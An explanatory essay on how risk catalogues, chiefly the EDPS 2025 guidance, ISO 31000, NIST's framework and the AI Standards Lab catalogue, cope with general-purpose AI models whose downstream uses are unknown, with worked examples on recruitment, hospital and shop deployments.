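# Risk catalogues for general-purpose AI models whose uses are not known in advance

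## What general-purpose models are and why their risks are hard to list

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into many products. "Foundation model" means much the same thing. The most familiar kind are the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though some general-purpose models produce images or video, or predict the structure of molecules. A risk catalogue is a list of things that can go wrong with AI, drawn up in advance for many developers to consult. Most catalogues developed around systems with a known use. The company that trains a general-purpose model doesn't know what people will use it for, so it has to list risks without knowing much about where they would arise.

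*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer builds a task-specific system, such as one that scores loan applications. The developer picks the task before training begins, collects past examples labelled with the right answers, and trains the system to reproduce those answers. A general-purpose language model instead learns by predicting missing words in large amounts of text, which doesn't tie it to a particular use such as lending, hiring or medicine. Other companies can later adapt it to any of these uses, and the original developer may not know how or why. *Article 3* of the EU's 2024 AI Act also defines these models by their breadth. They must show "significant generality" and competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks".

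Suppose one company trains a language model and three organisations take it up.

Three organisations might use the same general-purpose model for different tasks. A recruitment firm uses it to rank CVs. The firm's engineers wrote instructions for the model to score each CV against the job advert, and a recruiter reads the resulting list from the top. A hospital uses the model through a tool bought from a medical software company. The tool summarises doctors' and nurses' notes about a patient in half a page for the next doctor on shift. An online shop set up the model itself as a customer-service agent (a system that can take actions through other software as well as write text). The agent answers questions about orders, looks up deliveries and can issue refunds without an employee approving each one.

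### Models, systems and the people along the chain

The doctor or the shopper interacts with a system, but people often use "model" and "system" interchangeably. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to see how others define the two terms. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and considerable vagueness about the boundary between the two.

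Sun and colleagues propose a narrow definition of a model: the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) together with the architecture, which fixes how a computer uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. They define a system as one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that joins the parts. They count a component as part of the model if it consists of trained parameters. This test excludes the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, as well as any database of documents that the system searches before it answers. A small set of extra trained parameters attached to specialise the model counts as part of it. Filters on inputs and outputs are harder to classify because some are trained and others are plain rules.

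The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, illustrates the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A system can also contain separate models for different tasks, as in a voice translator that might use one to turn speech into text, another to translate the text and another to speak the result. The European Commission likewise says an AI agent is typically a system, since it will usually have some form of interface.

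Companies don't keep strictly to the distinction between model and system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and moved to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro also describes safety filtering in the product. The distinction matters because courts and regulators have to decide whose part of the product went wrong. Sun and colleagues cite the AlienChat case in China, where a court convicted an app's developers of producing obscene material. The court faulted the system rather than the underlying model, because parts the developers had added led the model to produce the material.

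Four parties matter along the chain. The upstream developer trains and releases the model. A downstream developer adapts it or builds it into a system, and a deployer uses the finished system in its own work. The affected person is at the end of the chain and may never use the system. The job applicant and the patient don't, but the shop's customer types to it directly. One company can hold several of these roles. The recruitment firm is both downstream developer and deployer, while the hospital is only a deployer because the medical software company built its system. Real chains can be longer, and Wang and colleagues also count data suppliers, computing suppliers and hosting services.

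EU law divides the chain a little differently. A "provider" is whoever develops a model or a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name. One product can therefore involve a provider of the model and a separate provider of the system, each with its own duties.

### Hosted access and released weights

How the upstream developer supplies the model affects what it can do later. With a hosted service, the model stays on computers that the developer or a partner controls, and customers send text and get text back through an application programming interface (API). The developer can filter requests, watch for abuse, change the model or cut off a customer.

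When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot recall the model, and users can remove safeguards more easily and work without being monitored. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, point out that a developer whose weights leak, like one who published them on purpose, cannot shut down the systems that other people build with them.

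According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case risk assessment of a model with released weights has to include what the model could do after someone has maliciously retrained it. Few evaluators do this, and it remains unclear how to do it rigorously. Releasing weights also has benefits, including independent safety research and less concentration of power in a few companies.

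Hosting does not solve the problem of unknown uses, though, because it gives the developer control but much less knowledge of how the model is used. A developer that hosts the model for the recruitment firm could at most see CVs arriving and scores going back. It could not see whether the recruiter reads two hundred names or stops at ten.

### The ISO 31000 vocabulary

Risk managers had a vocabulary for all this long before language models. The usual reference is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (ISO, 2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization that covers any kind of risk in any kind of organisation.

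ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A risk source is anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk. An event is an "occurrence or change of a particular set of circumstances", a consequence is the outcome of an event as it affects objectives, and a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. Imagine a lawyer who drafts documents with a language model. The model's tendency to invent court cases is the risk source. The event is that the lawyer files a brief citing a case that doesn't exist, and the consequence is that the client loses. A rule that a colleague looks up every citation is a control. (ISO adds, sensibly, that controls don't always have the effect people intended.)

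Distinguishing sources of risk from consequences can help avoid counting a single risk twice. A catalogue can easily mix the two, for example by listing "invented facts" (a source) and "loss of reputation" (a consequence) as separate entries.

The ISO guideline also defines risk in relation to an organisation's own objectives, and it counts unexpected benefits as risks. A recruitment firm that wants to fill posts quickly could therefore follow the whole procedure without listing any risks to applicants. The AI Act avoids this by defining risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) keeps the ISO terms but fixes the objective in advance: the handling of personal data must not impede people's fundamental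 rights.

To manage risk, an organisation first sets the scope, the context and its criteria, meaning how much risk of what type it will accept. It then identifies the risks by finding and describing them, and analyses how likely each one is, what its consequences would be and how well existing controls work. Next, it evaluates the results against its criteria to decide what needs action. It can treat a risk by dropping the activity, removing the source, making the event less likely or less damaging, sharing the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly accepting it. The organisation then checks whether the treatment worked and repeats the process if too much risk remains.

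A catalogue mostly helps with identifying risks. EDPS limits its guidance to identification and treatment, and leaves analysis and evaluation to each institution because it considers them too dependent on context. An upstream developer has a worse problem, which arises before identification. ISO says the context should reflect the specific environment of the activity, but that environment doesn't exist yet when a developer trains a general-purpose model.

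### Likelihood times severity

The usual formula is short:

Risk = Likelihood × Severity

EDPS calls severity "impact", grades likelihood and severity in four steps each, and uses a grid to combine the grades into a level of risk. The grid doesn't quite follow the formula of likelihood times severity. If the grades counted as 1 to 4, an unlikely event with very significant consequences and a very likely event with very limited consequences would both score 4. The grid rates the first "very high" and the second "medium". Giving severity more weight seems reasonable, but it means the multiplication in the formula is not entirely literal.

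Both factors depend on who uses the system, on whom, and for what. In the lawyer example, with made-up numbers, the model might invent a court case in 2% of its answers. A careful specialist who catches 95% of the inventions would let a false case through in 0.1% of answers. Someone representing himself in court might catch only 10% and let one through in 1.8% of answers, which is eighteen times as often with the same model. Severity can also vary, from the annoyance of losing an argument over a parking fine to a life ruined by deportation. An invented court case isn't even an error if a parent has the model write a bedtime story about a judge.

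For the upstream developer the sum looks like this:

Risk across all uses = the sum, over every use, of (how common the use is × likelihood of harm in that use × severity of that harm)

The developer can measure part of the likelihood, such as the 2%, but even that figure is unreliable because performance changes with the instructions and further training that downstream companies add. The developer mostly cannot see how common each use is or how badly an error would hurt someone in that use.

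Wang and colleagues think that rules aimed at the model itself will tend to be broad but shallow. Writing children's stories, drafting legal documents and helping programmers raise different worries, and these uses share mainly technical features, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues think regulators should look at uses and their effects, and rely on technical features only in narrow cases where, among other conditions, the risk is severe and plausibly due to the technology itself. Barrett and colleagues are more hopeful about addressing risks at the model level. They wrote their guidance to deal with underlying risks without "great certainty about each specific end-use application", and they expect developers to identify reasonably foreseeable uses and misuses before release. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, had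 already given a reason to work at that level: applications often inherit the flaws of the model beneath them, so one flaw could spread to thousands of systems.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The upstream developer can find and list a flaw that is present wherever the model is used, which spares every hospital and shop from having to discover it separately. But the developer's testing cannot determine whether that flaw will hurt anybody in a given hospital.

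### Whether the list is right, and who acts on it

It is easy to confuse two questions about a list of risks. The first is coverage, or what share of the risks that really arise is on the list. The second is assignment, or who has to deal with each risk.

Assigning responsibility for risks is fairly simple within a single organisation. ISO tells top management to name "risk owners", people with the authority and accountability to manage a risk. A chain of separate companies has no top management to do this. Barrett and colleagues suggest that each company take on the tasks for which it has enough information and capability, or substantially more than the others in the chain. But the necessary information and capability are often split between companies. As *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes, a company that builds a system on someone else's model depends on upstream assurances about how the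 model behaves. Some of these builders also make systems much more capable than the model alone. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats them as best placed to carry at least some of the responsibility, but they are hard to identify among the many companies building systems.

A risk catalogue can fail because nobody takes responsibility for a risk it lists, or because it leaves a risk out. For example, a model's developer might list the risk that the model invents court cases and note that users should check citations, while a law firm using the model lists the same risk and notes that the supplier tests for it. Both have listed the risk, but nobody is checking for it. Two companies might also sign a contract that divides ten risks between them, then encounter an eleventh that the contract doesn't cover.

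## Catalogues that sort risks by life-cycle phase

A phase-based catalogue assigns each risk to one or more stages in an AI system's life, from planning to shutdown. A team can look up its current stage to see which risks to check for. This suits engineers, who already plan their work in stages, but it works less well for general-purpose models because many separate projects start from the same model. The guidance on AI risk management that EDPS published on 11 November 2025 is a clear example of this format.

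### Who the guidance is for

The EDPS wrote the guidance for EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies when they act as "controllers", meaning that they decide why and how to use people's personal data. It is meant for their staff who buy, build and run AI systems, from software developers to data protection officers. The guidance covers every type of AI, but the only countermeasures it describes are technical. A companion document, which the EDPS revised two weeks earlier, advises on using generative AI lawfully.

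The catalogue defines risk narrowly. Its aim is to protect people's fundamental rights, but EDPS counts something as a risk event only if it would break a specific provision of the data protection regulation that binds EU institutions. EDPS calls compliance with those provisions a "proxy" for the wider aim. This leaves fifteen risks, most of them under data protection principles such as fairness and security. None of them covers the money an online shop would lose if its agent refunded the wrong order.

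### Nine phases and a checklist

Suppose an EU agency wants software that sends incoming complaints to the right department. In the first phase, *inception and analysis*, the agency defines the problem and picks a type of model. It gathers and cleans old complaints in *data acquisition and preparation*, then trains and tunes the system in *development*. In *verification and validation*, it tests the system against its original requirements. It installs the system in its final environment, such as a server, in *deployment*, and *operation and monitoring* covers everyday use. *Continuous validation* applies only to systems that keep learning while people use them. In *re-evaluation*, the agency compares the results with the risks it had identified, and in *retirement* it shuts the system down.

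Annex 3 of the guidance turns these phases into a checklist:

| Phase | Number of risks | Risks that EDPS lists |
|---|---|---|
| Inception and analysis | 1 | Algorithmic bias |
| Data acquisition and preparation | 6 | Poor-quality training data; biased training data; overfitting; inaccurate output; indiscriminate collection; data storage and breaches |
| Development | 2 | Incomplete access to a person's data; incomplete correction or erasure |
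| Verification and validation | 9 | Unexplainable system; poor-quality training data; biased training data; overfitting; algorithmic bias; interpretation bias; inaccurate output; indiscriminate collection; data storage and breaches |
| Deployment | 0 | "None" |
| Operation and monitoring | 10 | Unexplainable system; overfitting; interpretation bias; inaccurate output; data drift; disclosure of training data; data storage and breaches; leaks through APIs; incomplete access; incomplete correction or erasure |
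| Continuous validation | 6 | Unexplainable system; overfitting; algorithmic bias; data drift; disclosure of training data; data storage and breaches |
| Re-evaluation | 11 | Unexplainable system; poor-quality training data; biased training data; overfitting; algorithmic bias; interpretation bias; inaccurate output; data drift; indiscriminate collection; disclosure of training data; data storage and breaches |
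| Retirement | 0 | "None" |

Algorithmic bias comes from the design of a system rather than from its data. Overfitting occurs when a system learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. Interpretation bias is a mistake by the people who read the output. Data drift is a change over time in the data a system receives. EDPS illustrates drift with a credit-scoring model that learned from loans in a stable economy and then has to score applicants during a crisis.

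The table has 45 entries but only 14 different risks, because most risks appear more than once. For example, the agency could remove biased complaints when it collects them, catch the bias in testing, or discover it a year later in re-evaluation. The guidance also describes each risk and lists possible countermeasures, so the checklist works as an index to the rest of the document.

A separate table covers institutions that buy a system. Its first five phases are preparation, call for tenders, selection, award and contract, and execution. The phases from verification to retirement follow, with the same entries as in the other table. The fifteenth risk, unclear information from the provider, appears only in the table for buyers. It is the only risk listed under the call for tenders, while selection lists both this risk and that of an unexplainable system. The other three purchasing phases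 are marked "None".

The buyer's table has no rows for inception, data or development because the supplier has already completed those phases. The EDPS tells the buyer to ask how the supplier handled the risks in them before choosing a product. The empty contract row is a bit odd, since a buyer could use the contract to secure the right to an answer.

The checklist shows when a risk can appear, which is often later than the best time to deal with it. For example, a model can repeat personal details from its training data. EDPS lists this risk only from the operation phase onward, yet three of its four countermeasures, such as collecting less data or replacing street addresses with postcodes, concern the training data. A team that read the table one row at a time would learn of the risk after the easiest time to prevent it. Similarly, overfitting is missing from the development row, even though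 training happens in that phase and one of the fixes is to stop training early.

Within one organisation this is a small problem, because someone can read the whole table at the start. With a general-purpose model, one company may be the only one able to prevent a risk that appears years later in another company's product.

### A first phase that needs a problem

An upstream developer that does not know how its model will be used cannot complete the first phase, inception, which EDPS describes as "clearly defining the problem the AI system is intended to solve". The next three phases depend on that definition. The right training data depends on the system's objectives, development means training the system for "specific pre-defined limited functions", and validation checks the result against the requirements set at inception.

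Writing "be useful for many tasks" in the box wouldn't help a developer much with the later rows. The complaints agency can tell that it doesn't need people's dates of birth to find the right department. But if the purpose is almost anything, almost any personal detail might be relevant, so it's hard to say what would count as indiscriminate collection.

Upstream developers can set some requirements, such as targets for mathematics or programming and rules about which requests the model should refuse. EDPS splits testing into two questions: "Are we building the product correctly?" and "Are we building the right product?" An upstream developer can answer much of the first, but nobody can say whether a model is the right product for ranking CVs until a recruitment firm decides to use it that way.

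### The empty deployment row

EDPS lists "None" next to deployment because it defines that phase as only the step of putting the system where it will run. Use is a separate phase in the next row, which has ten entries. Other authors define deployment differently. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) combines it with everyday operation, so it lists many risks there, including invented facts, misuse and users who trust the system too much.

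Still, companies make important choices at this step. Before the online shop switches on its agent, the shop has to decide which customer records the agent can open and whether the agent can issue refunds without approval. The hospital has to decide whether the next doctor sees the half-page summary alongside the full notes or instead of them. In a project with one known purpose, the team could settle such questions at inception and test the answers during validation, but a general-purpose model is already finished by the time anyone asks them. A downstream team that followed the table would find nothing to check when it connected the model to its refund software.

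Developers of the most advanced models have a similar gap in their practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers have to examine a system's operating context, among other things, for sources of risk, but finds that they currently examine it less systematically.

An entry of "None" is harder to defend for the retirement phase, because logs, backups and the model itself can still contain personal data after the system stops running.

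### Risks without a ranking

EDPS deliberately gives no likelihood or severity for any of its risks, so the number of entries in a row doesn't measure how dangerous that phase is. Operation has ten entries and inception has one, but a bad choice at inception could easily do more harm than all ten operation risks. If an institution grades the risks itself and finds that it can't reduce them by reasonable means, it has to look for another solution and consult EDPS.

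It makes sense to leave the grading to an institution that knows how it will use the software. The complaints agency can count the complaints it gets, check how often the software picks the wrong department, and ask how a week's delay affects the person who complained. The grid that EDPS offers for this grading comes from a 2023 report by an outside expert, Isabel Barberá, on software that also has a single well-defined task, picking out names in a text.

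If an upstream developer did not grade the risks itself, its customers would have to. Each customer could grade its own system, but someone would still have to combine the results to learn how risky the model is overall. None of those grades would exist yet when the developer decides whether to release the model.

### One build, three further life cycles

The upstream developer works through the table's phases once and releases its model, but the recruitment firm then has to start again at inception, this time for the problem of ranking CVs. Its data are CVs and job adverts, its development phase consists of writing instructions for the model, and it needs its own tests, monitoring and eventual shutdown. The shop does the same for its agent, as does the medical software company for its summary tool. Each hospital that wants that tool then follows the procurement route to buy it.

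The phases now form a tree instead of a single line, with the upstream developer's life cycle as the trunk. Each company that builds on the model adds a branch, which can split again when that company sells to others. The nine rows become thirty-six, nine for the developer and nine for each of the three systems, not counting the hospital's own procurement table.

The life cycles also run on different schedules. If the developer retires a hosted model, the shop has to switch to another one in the middle of its operation phase and go back to testing. An update to the model can also make new testing necessary, but the shop might not notice the change.

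The upstream developer can fill in parts of a life-cycle catalogue. It can describe what text it collected, what personal data it kept and how it secured that data. It can test whether the model repeats passages from its training data, explain its choice of architecture and report how the model performs on general tests. These answers are useful whatever the model is later used for, and downstream companies could not produce most of them, especially those about training data.

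Only a downstream company can fill in most of the operation row, because it depends on people the developer never meets. To illustrate interpretation bias, EDPS describes medical staff who read a score of 0.8 as a definite diagnosis when it is only a probability. A recruiter could misread CV scores in the same way, and only the recruitment firm could notice. The firm would also be the first to see data drift, for instance if applicants began writing their CVs with a chatbot and the CVs all started to look alike. The shop's refund limits belong in this row too, although the table has no entry for them.

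Some entries need information from two companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) asks buyers to compare the demographics of the training data with those of the people the system will deal with. If the buyer is a recruitment firm, it has information about its applicants but the developer has the training data, so neither can make the comparison alone. The EDPS warns buyers that many providers may offer only "vague or limited information" about their data.

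Other entries describe risks for which no one has a good technical solution. For example, a person may ask for her data to be deleted from a deep neural network, but the EDPS considers it impossible to identify which parameters represent her. Filtering her details out of the model's answers is a fallback, but it leaves the parameters unchanged.

Other risks exist only across multiple deployments of the same model. Suppose a hundred recruitment firms rank CVs with one model, and a quirk in the model puts the same applicant near the bottom every time. All hundred firms reject the applicant, who has no idea why, but each firm sees only one weak candidate. A firm could fill in every row of its own risk table perfectly and still miss this, because every row covers a single system.

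### What can be said for the guidance

The EDPS did not set out to solve this problem. It says its list is not exhaustive and includes only some of the most pressing issues. Mondaq's legal commentary *Inside the EDPS AI Risk Management Framework for EU EUIs* calls the scope "deliberately narrow" because the guidance addresses only EU institutions. An EU agency that builds a system for itself knows what the system is for and whom it affects, so it can fill in every row for its own life cycle. The checklist probably saves such an agency a lot of work.

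The guidance also sensibly allows for risks missing from the list. EDPS expects that new risks may appear during re-evaluation, and these go into the next round of risk management.

The defence is good but incomplete. When EDPS announced the guidance, it also recommended it to private companies and other public organisations, some of which will build on general-purpose models, as EU agencies do. EDPS notes that many AI systems use another company's model through an API, but the risk it links to this is that a badly secured connection could leak data. Faults in the model itself come under the general entries, as if the agency had trained it.

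The loop through re-evaluation also stays within one organisation. A hospital that discovers a new kind of error in its summaries would add it to its own list of risks, but nothing in the checklist prompts it to tell the medical software company or the model's developer. Other hospitals may then have to discover the same error for themselves.

### A catalogue written for general-purpose models

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) at the AI Standards Lab wrote *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* specifically for general-purpose AI. Anyone can copy its short, self-contained entries into a technical standard or code of practice, especially one that supports the EU's AI Act. Each entry is either a risk source or a measure for managing risk, and the catalogue marks the less mature measures as experimental.

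They designed the list of risk sources as a checklist so that engineers are less likely to overlook something. They recommend using it alongside other methods, such as hiring specialists who know about past incidents. Like EDPS, they warn that the list is not exhaustive and leave readers to work out how likely and severe each risk is in their own situation.

The catalogue is sorted only partly by phase. It has chapters on developing, evaluating and deploying a model, but also on attacks, agents, cybersecurity and the impacts of AI. Gipiškis and colleagues present the headings as a search aid and accept that some overlap.

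The deployment chapter again contains almost no risks. Of its 27 entries, 26 are labelled as measures, including diagrams for tracing the causes of an accident, gradual release to a growing number of users, and watermarks on AI output. One of the 26 describes developers disagreeing over how cautiously to release similar models, which looks like a mislabelled risk. The only entry labelled as a risk source is that a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights. That problem belongs to retirement, the other phase where EDPS wrote "None".

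The risks of using a model are mostly in the last chapter, on impacts, which has 38 risk sources sorted by themes such as disinformation, finance, weapons and bias. This is reasonable, since someone could use a model for harassment or fraud on any branch of the tree. But it also means that the catalogue is no longer organised by stage once people start to use the model in different ways.

Gipiškis and colleagues list eight risk sources for further training (often called fine-tuning) in the chapter on model development, but some of these arise after the original developer has finished. A downstream company might train the model on harmless data of its own and unintentionally weaken the safeguards, or give the model abilities that its developer never anticipated. This is a development risk for the downstream company, but for the original developer it arises after release. A reader can't tell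 from the heading which company's development phase an entry refers to.

A diagram in an appendix to the catalogue shows the life cycle branching, as one model passes through further training and added safety components and then becomes part of several systems. The catalogue also lists "homogenization" as a risk source. Systems built on the same few models can fail in the same way, so a hundred recruitment firms using such systems could repeatedly reject the same people.

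Some of their measures would help link a model's development to its later uses. They suggest that upstream developers encourage deployers to run their own tests, because deployers understand the use better and can more easily foresee how it might fail. Deployers can report serious problems to the developer, who can also watch publications, online forums and API traffic for unexpected uses. For example, a model might give convincing medical advice although nobody built it for that or checked whether the advice was right.

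### Newer stage-based schemes

More recent authors have kept the stages and changed what happens at each one. Catapang replaces the checklist with gates that a system must pass at each of four stages: data collection, training, deployment and monitoring. One gate sets measurable limits for performance and safety, another covers legal and procedural duties, and a third sets carbon and water budgets. A system that misses a limit can't move on, which makes the gates much harder to ignore than a checklist. Catapang sets out a plan for testing the gates, with success criteria fixed in advance, but doesn't claim that they work better than existing methods.

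The scheme still follows a single pipeline. Its training stage includes the original training on general text and later training for a specific task, though different companies may carry out these steps years apart. A limit on biased output would also need a different value for CV ranking than for bedtime stories, and the upstream developer doesn't know which one to apply.

The Council of Europe's *Expert Report on Privacy and Data Protection Risks in Large Language Models* includes integration among the phases in which privacy risks arise, so its life cycle at least covers the step at which another company builds the model into its own product.

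*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) comes closer to handling a model with many uses, because it analyses each use separately. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, commissioned the report at the Croatian authority's request. The report covers three uses of language models: a chatbot for customer queries, a system that monitors and supports students, and an assistant that manages travel and schedules. A developer that copied this approach before releasing a model would still have to guess which uses to describe.

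## Breaking risks down by principle

A principle-based breakdown starts from a rule that should hold whatever a system does, such as treating people fairly, and lists the ways a system could break it. This looks more promising for a general-purpose model than a list of phases, because people can agree on the rule before anyone has chosen a use. The EDPS organises the main text of its guidance this way and puts the phase checklist in an annex.

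### From a principle to a list of risks

Data minimisation is the easiest principle to trace through the method, since the EDPS derives only one risk from it. The organisation first picks the principle, which in EU law requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. It then defines the event to avoid as a breach of that principle, in this case collecting or keeping more personal data than the system needs. Next it looks for causes. Machine learning depends on data, so developers tend to gather whatever they can get. Finally, it attaches measures to the causes, such as working out beforehand which types of data are likely to help, training on a representative sample instead of the full dataset, or replacing names with codes.

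Finding the causes requires most of the judgement. An organisation cannot tell from a principle whether it has found them all, so two careful teams could start from the same sentence of law and list different causes.

The fifteen risks in the EDPS guidance can also overlap, so they aren't fifteen separate breaches. The guidance lists biased training data and inaccurate output as separate risks, although the bias can cause the inaccuracy. It puts overfitting under fairness, but overfitting can also make output inaccurate or expose someone's personal details.

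### The fifteen risks by principle

EDPS begins with a precondition rather than a principle. An institution has to understand its system well enough to notice errors, bias and misuse, and the risk is that it can't. EDPS separates interpretability, which is how well a person can follow the model's inner workings, from explainability, which is how well someone can account for a particular output. Its example of an interpretable model is a formula for house prices:

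Price = 100,000 + (50 × square metres) + (10,000 × rooms) + (30,000 × postcode score)

In a house-price formula, anyone can see that an extra room adds 10,000. A neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays has no such formula, but a tool called LIME can change parts of the image, track how the diagnosis changes, and highlight the areas that mattered most. A large language model is much more like the X-ray network than the house-price formula.

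There are five risks to fairness. The first is mistakes in the training data, such as wrongly labelled images. The second is bias in data that is otherwise correct. For example, a healthcare system that learned mostly from urban hospitals may work less well for rural patients. The third is overfitting. The fourth is algorithmic bias, which comes from design choices. The EDPS gives the example of COMPAS, which predicts reoffending in the US justice system and had a bias against African American defendants. One cause was that the model wrongly used a straight-line relationship between some of its inputs and the prediction. The fifth is that people misread the output. Measures against these risks include balancing the data, comparing results across groups, and looking for inputs that stand in for sensitive ones, as a postcode can for income.

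EDPS separates two meanings of "accuracy". In data protection law, it means that personal data must be correct, and an organisation must fix or delete data that are inaccurate for their purpose. Engineers use it for the share of a system's answers that are right, which EDPS calls "statistical accuracy". The main risk under this principle is that a system produces false personal data. A language model can do this even after training on good data, because it predicts a likely answer instead of following rules that someone checked in advance. Data drift can also cause wrong output. EDPS lists unclear information from the provider under this principle too, which seems slightly out of place, since a buyer needs that information for every principle.

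Under security, EDPS covers only threats specific to AI, not ordinary computer crime. The three risks are disclosure of training data in the model's output, breaches of stored data, and leaks through APIs. Disclosure can take several forms. The model may repeat a passage word for word. An attacker may also notice that the model is unusually confident about a particular person and infer that the person's data were in the training set, or reconstruct sensitive details from many outputs. One measure EDPS lists against disclosure is a method that stops a model from copying its training text exactly. It comes from a paper by Daphne Ippolito and colleagues whose title includes the words "Gives a False Sense of Privacy". A filter for exact copies could still let through a home address with one word changed.

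The remaining two risks, incomplete identification of personal data and incomplete correction or erasure, concern people's rights over their data. People can ask an organisation to show them their data, correct it or erase it, but the organisation has to find the data first. EDPS points out that even if engineers could find the parameters that represent one person, the same parameters might also represent people who resemble her. "Exact unlearning" means retraining the model from scratch without her data, which works but is often expensive. Approximate unlearning makes smaller changes to the parameters and may leave traces of the data.

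Some of these measures conflict. Fairness calls for data from many kinds of people, including groups that the dataset underrepresents, while data minimisation calls for less data. The EDPS says developers must balance the two. A developer with a known purpose can at least ask whether adding another type of data would serve that purpose well enough to justify including it.

### NIST's broader set

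The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers much more than personal data. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations of any size in any sector. In one of its chapters, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the agency lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

- correct and consistent performance of its intended job ("valid and reliable")
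- safety
- security against attacks, and resilience when something unexpected happens
- openness about the system, with someone accountable for it
- workings and output that people can understand
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including control of harmful bias

A reader can derive risks from each characteristic by asking how a system could lack it. NIST gives some examples, such as attackers tampering with training data, but covers causes and measures less systematically than EDPS.

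NIST's wider scope covers failures by the systems in the running example. A hospital summary that leaves out a drug allergy would be a safety problem, because NIST's definition of safety covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. Refunding the wrong order would be a reliability failure. NIST also defines fairness more broadly, so a system with balanced predictions across demographic groups could still be unfair if people with disabilities can't use it.

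NIST treats "valid and reliable" as a necessary condition for trustworthiness and as the base for the other characteristics. It uses an ISO definition of validation, which requires evidence that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". A general-purpose model has no specific intended use, so on a strict reading its developer can't satisfy even this first characteristic. NIST's definition of robustness is more helpful. A robust system should work under a broad range of conditions, including uses that nobody anticipated at first, and should minimize harm in unexpected settings. Developers of general-purpose models should aim for this, though NIST doesn't say how many settings would be enough to test.

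The two sets also use the same terms differently, which complicates combining them. EDPS uses "interpretability" for the inner workings of a model and "explainability" for the reasons behind a particular output. NIST nearly reverses them, using "explainability" for the mechanisms and "interpretability" for what an output means in context. A developer who tells a hospital that its model is "interpretable" could be promising that people can understand how the model works internally or that they can understand what its outputs mean in context.

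### What a developer can test without a use

The principles differ in how much an upstream developer can check before anyone builds a product. Most of them split into a part that concerns the model and a part that concerns its use:

| Principle | What the developer can check on the model and its training data | What depends on the use |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How far experts can trace the way the model produces an output | Whether a recruiter understands why an applicant ranks low |
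| Fairness | Whether changing a name or pronoun changes the output | Whether applicants for a particular job get a fair ranking |
| Accuracy | How often the model gives wrong answers to a fixed set of questions | How many statements about real people are wrong, and whether that is acceptable |
| Data minimisation | Which personal data the training set contains | Whether those data are necessary for the purpose |
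| Security | Whether the model reveals its training data | Which records the finished system can open, and who can reach it |
| People's rights | Whether the developer can find and remove a person's training data | Whether someone can correct a false statement in a patient's summary |

Leakage of training data is probably the clearest example of a risk that the developer can test on the model alone. The developer can give the model the opening lines of a document from the training set and see whether it continues the document word for word. The developer can also compare the model's confidence about people in the training set with its confidence about similar people who weren't in it. A hospital that uses the model would struggle to run either test, because it doesn't have the training data. If the model printed a plausible home address, the hospital couldn't tell whether the address came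 from the training data or was made up.

EDPS notes that a model can answer the same request differently each time, so testers cannot guarantee that they have extracted everything. A developer that finds no leaks has shown only that its own attempts failed. The harm from a leak also depends on the system around the model. A chatbot could print someone's address, but a recruitment tool that displays only a score from one to ten could not easily do so.

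A developer can test fairness only in part. WinoBias, one of the benchmarks that EDPS lists, measures bias in how a language model responds to gendered pronouns. A developer could also give the model two identical CVs with different names and compare the scores. A difference would matter to every recruitment firm, but even if the scores matched, a firm would still need to check its own instructions to the model. These might tell the model to mark down gaps in employment, which would hurt people who took time off to raise children, and a test that changes only the name would not detect this.

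Of the principles, data minimisation depends most on a purpose. A developer could try to get around this by declaring that the purpose is to train a general-purpose model, then testing which data the training needs. For example, it could replace street addresses with postcodes in the training data, train a small model on each version, and see whether performance drops. If nothing gets worse, the developer has a good reason to drop the addresses. But if performance drops on a benchmark, the developer has learned only that addresses help with that benchmark, not whether ranking CVs or summarising medical notes requires them.

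### One model in two shops

The accuracy figure that a developer measures and publishes isn't enough, even though accuracy looks like a property of the model. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose two online shops use the same model to flag refund requests that look fraudulent. The model catches 90% of fraudulent requests and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. Each shop receives 1,000 requests, all from different customers.

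At a phone shop, 100 of the 1,000 requests are fraudulent. The model flags 90 of them, along with 45 of the 900 honest requests, so about 67% of its 135 flags are right.

At a shop that sells garden tools, 5 of the 1,000 requests are fraudulent. The model correctly flags 4.5 of these on average and wrongly flags about 50 of the 995 honest requests, so only about 8% of its flags are right.

The general formula is:

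Share of flags that are right = (c × p) / (c × p + f × (1 − p))

Here c is the share of true cases that the model catches, f is the share of other cases that it wrongly flags, and p is the share of true cases among all cases. For the phone shop this gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), and for the garden shop 0.0045 / (0.0045 + 0.04975). The developer can measure c and f on test data, although both may change with a new group of customers. It can't measure p, which depends on the shop.

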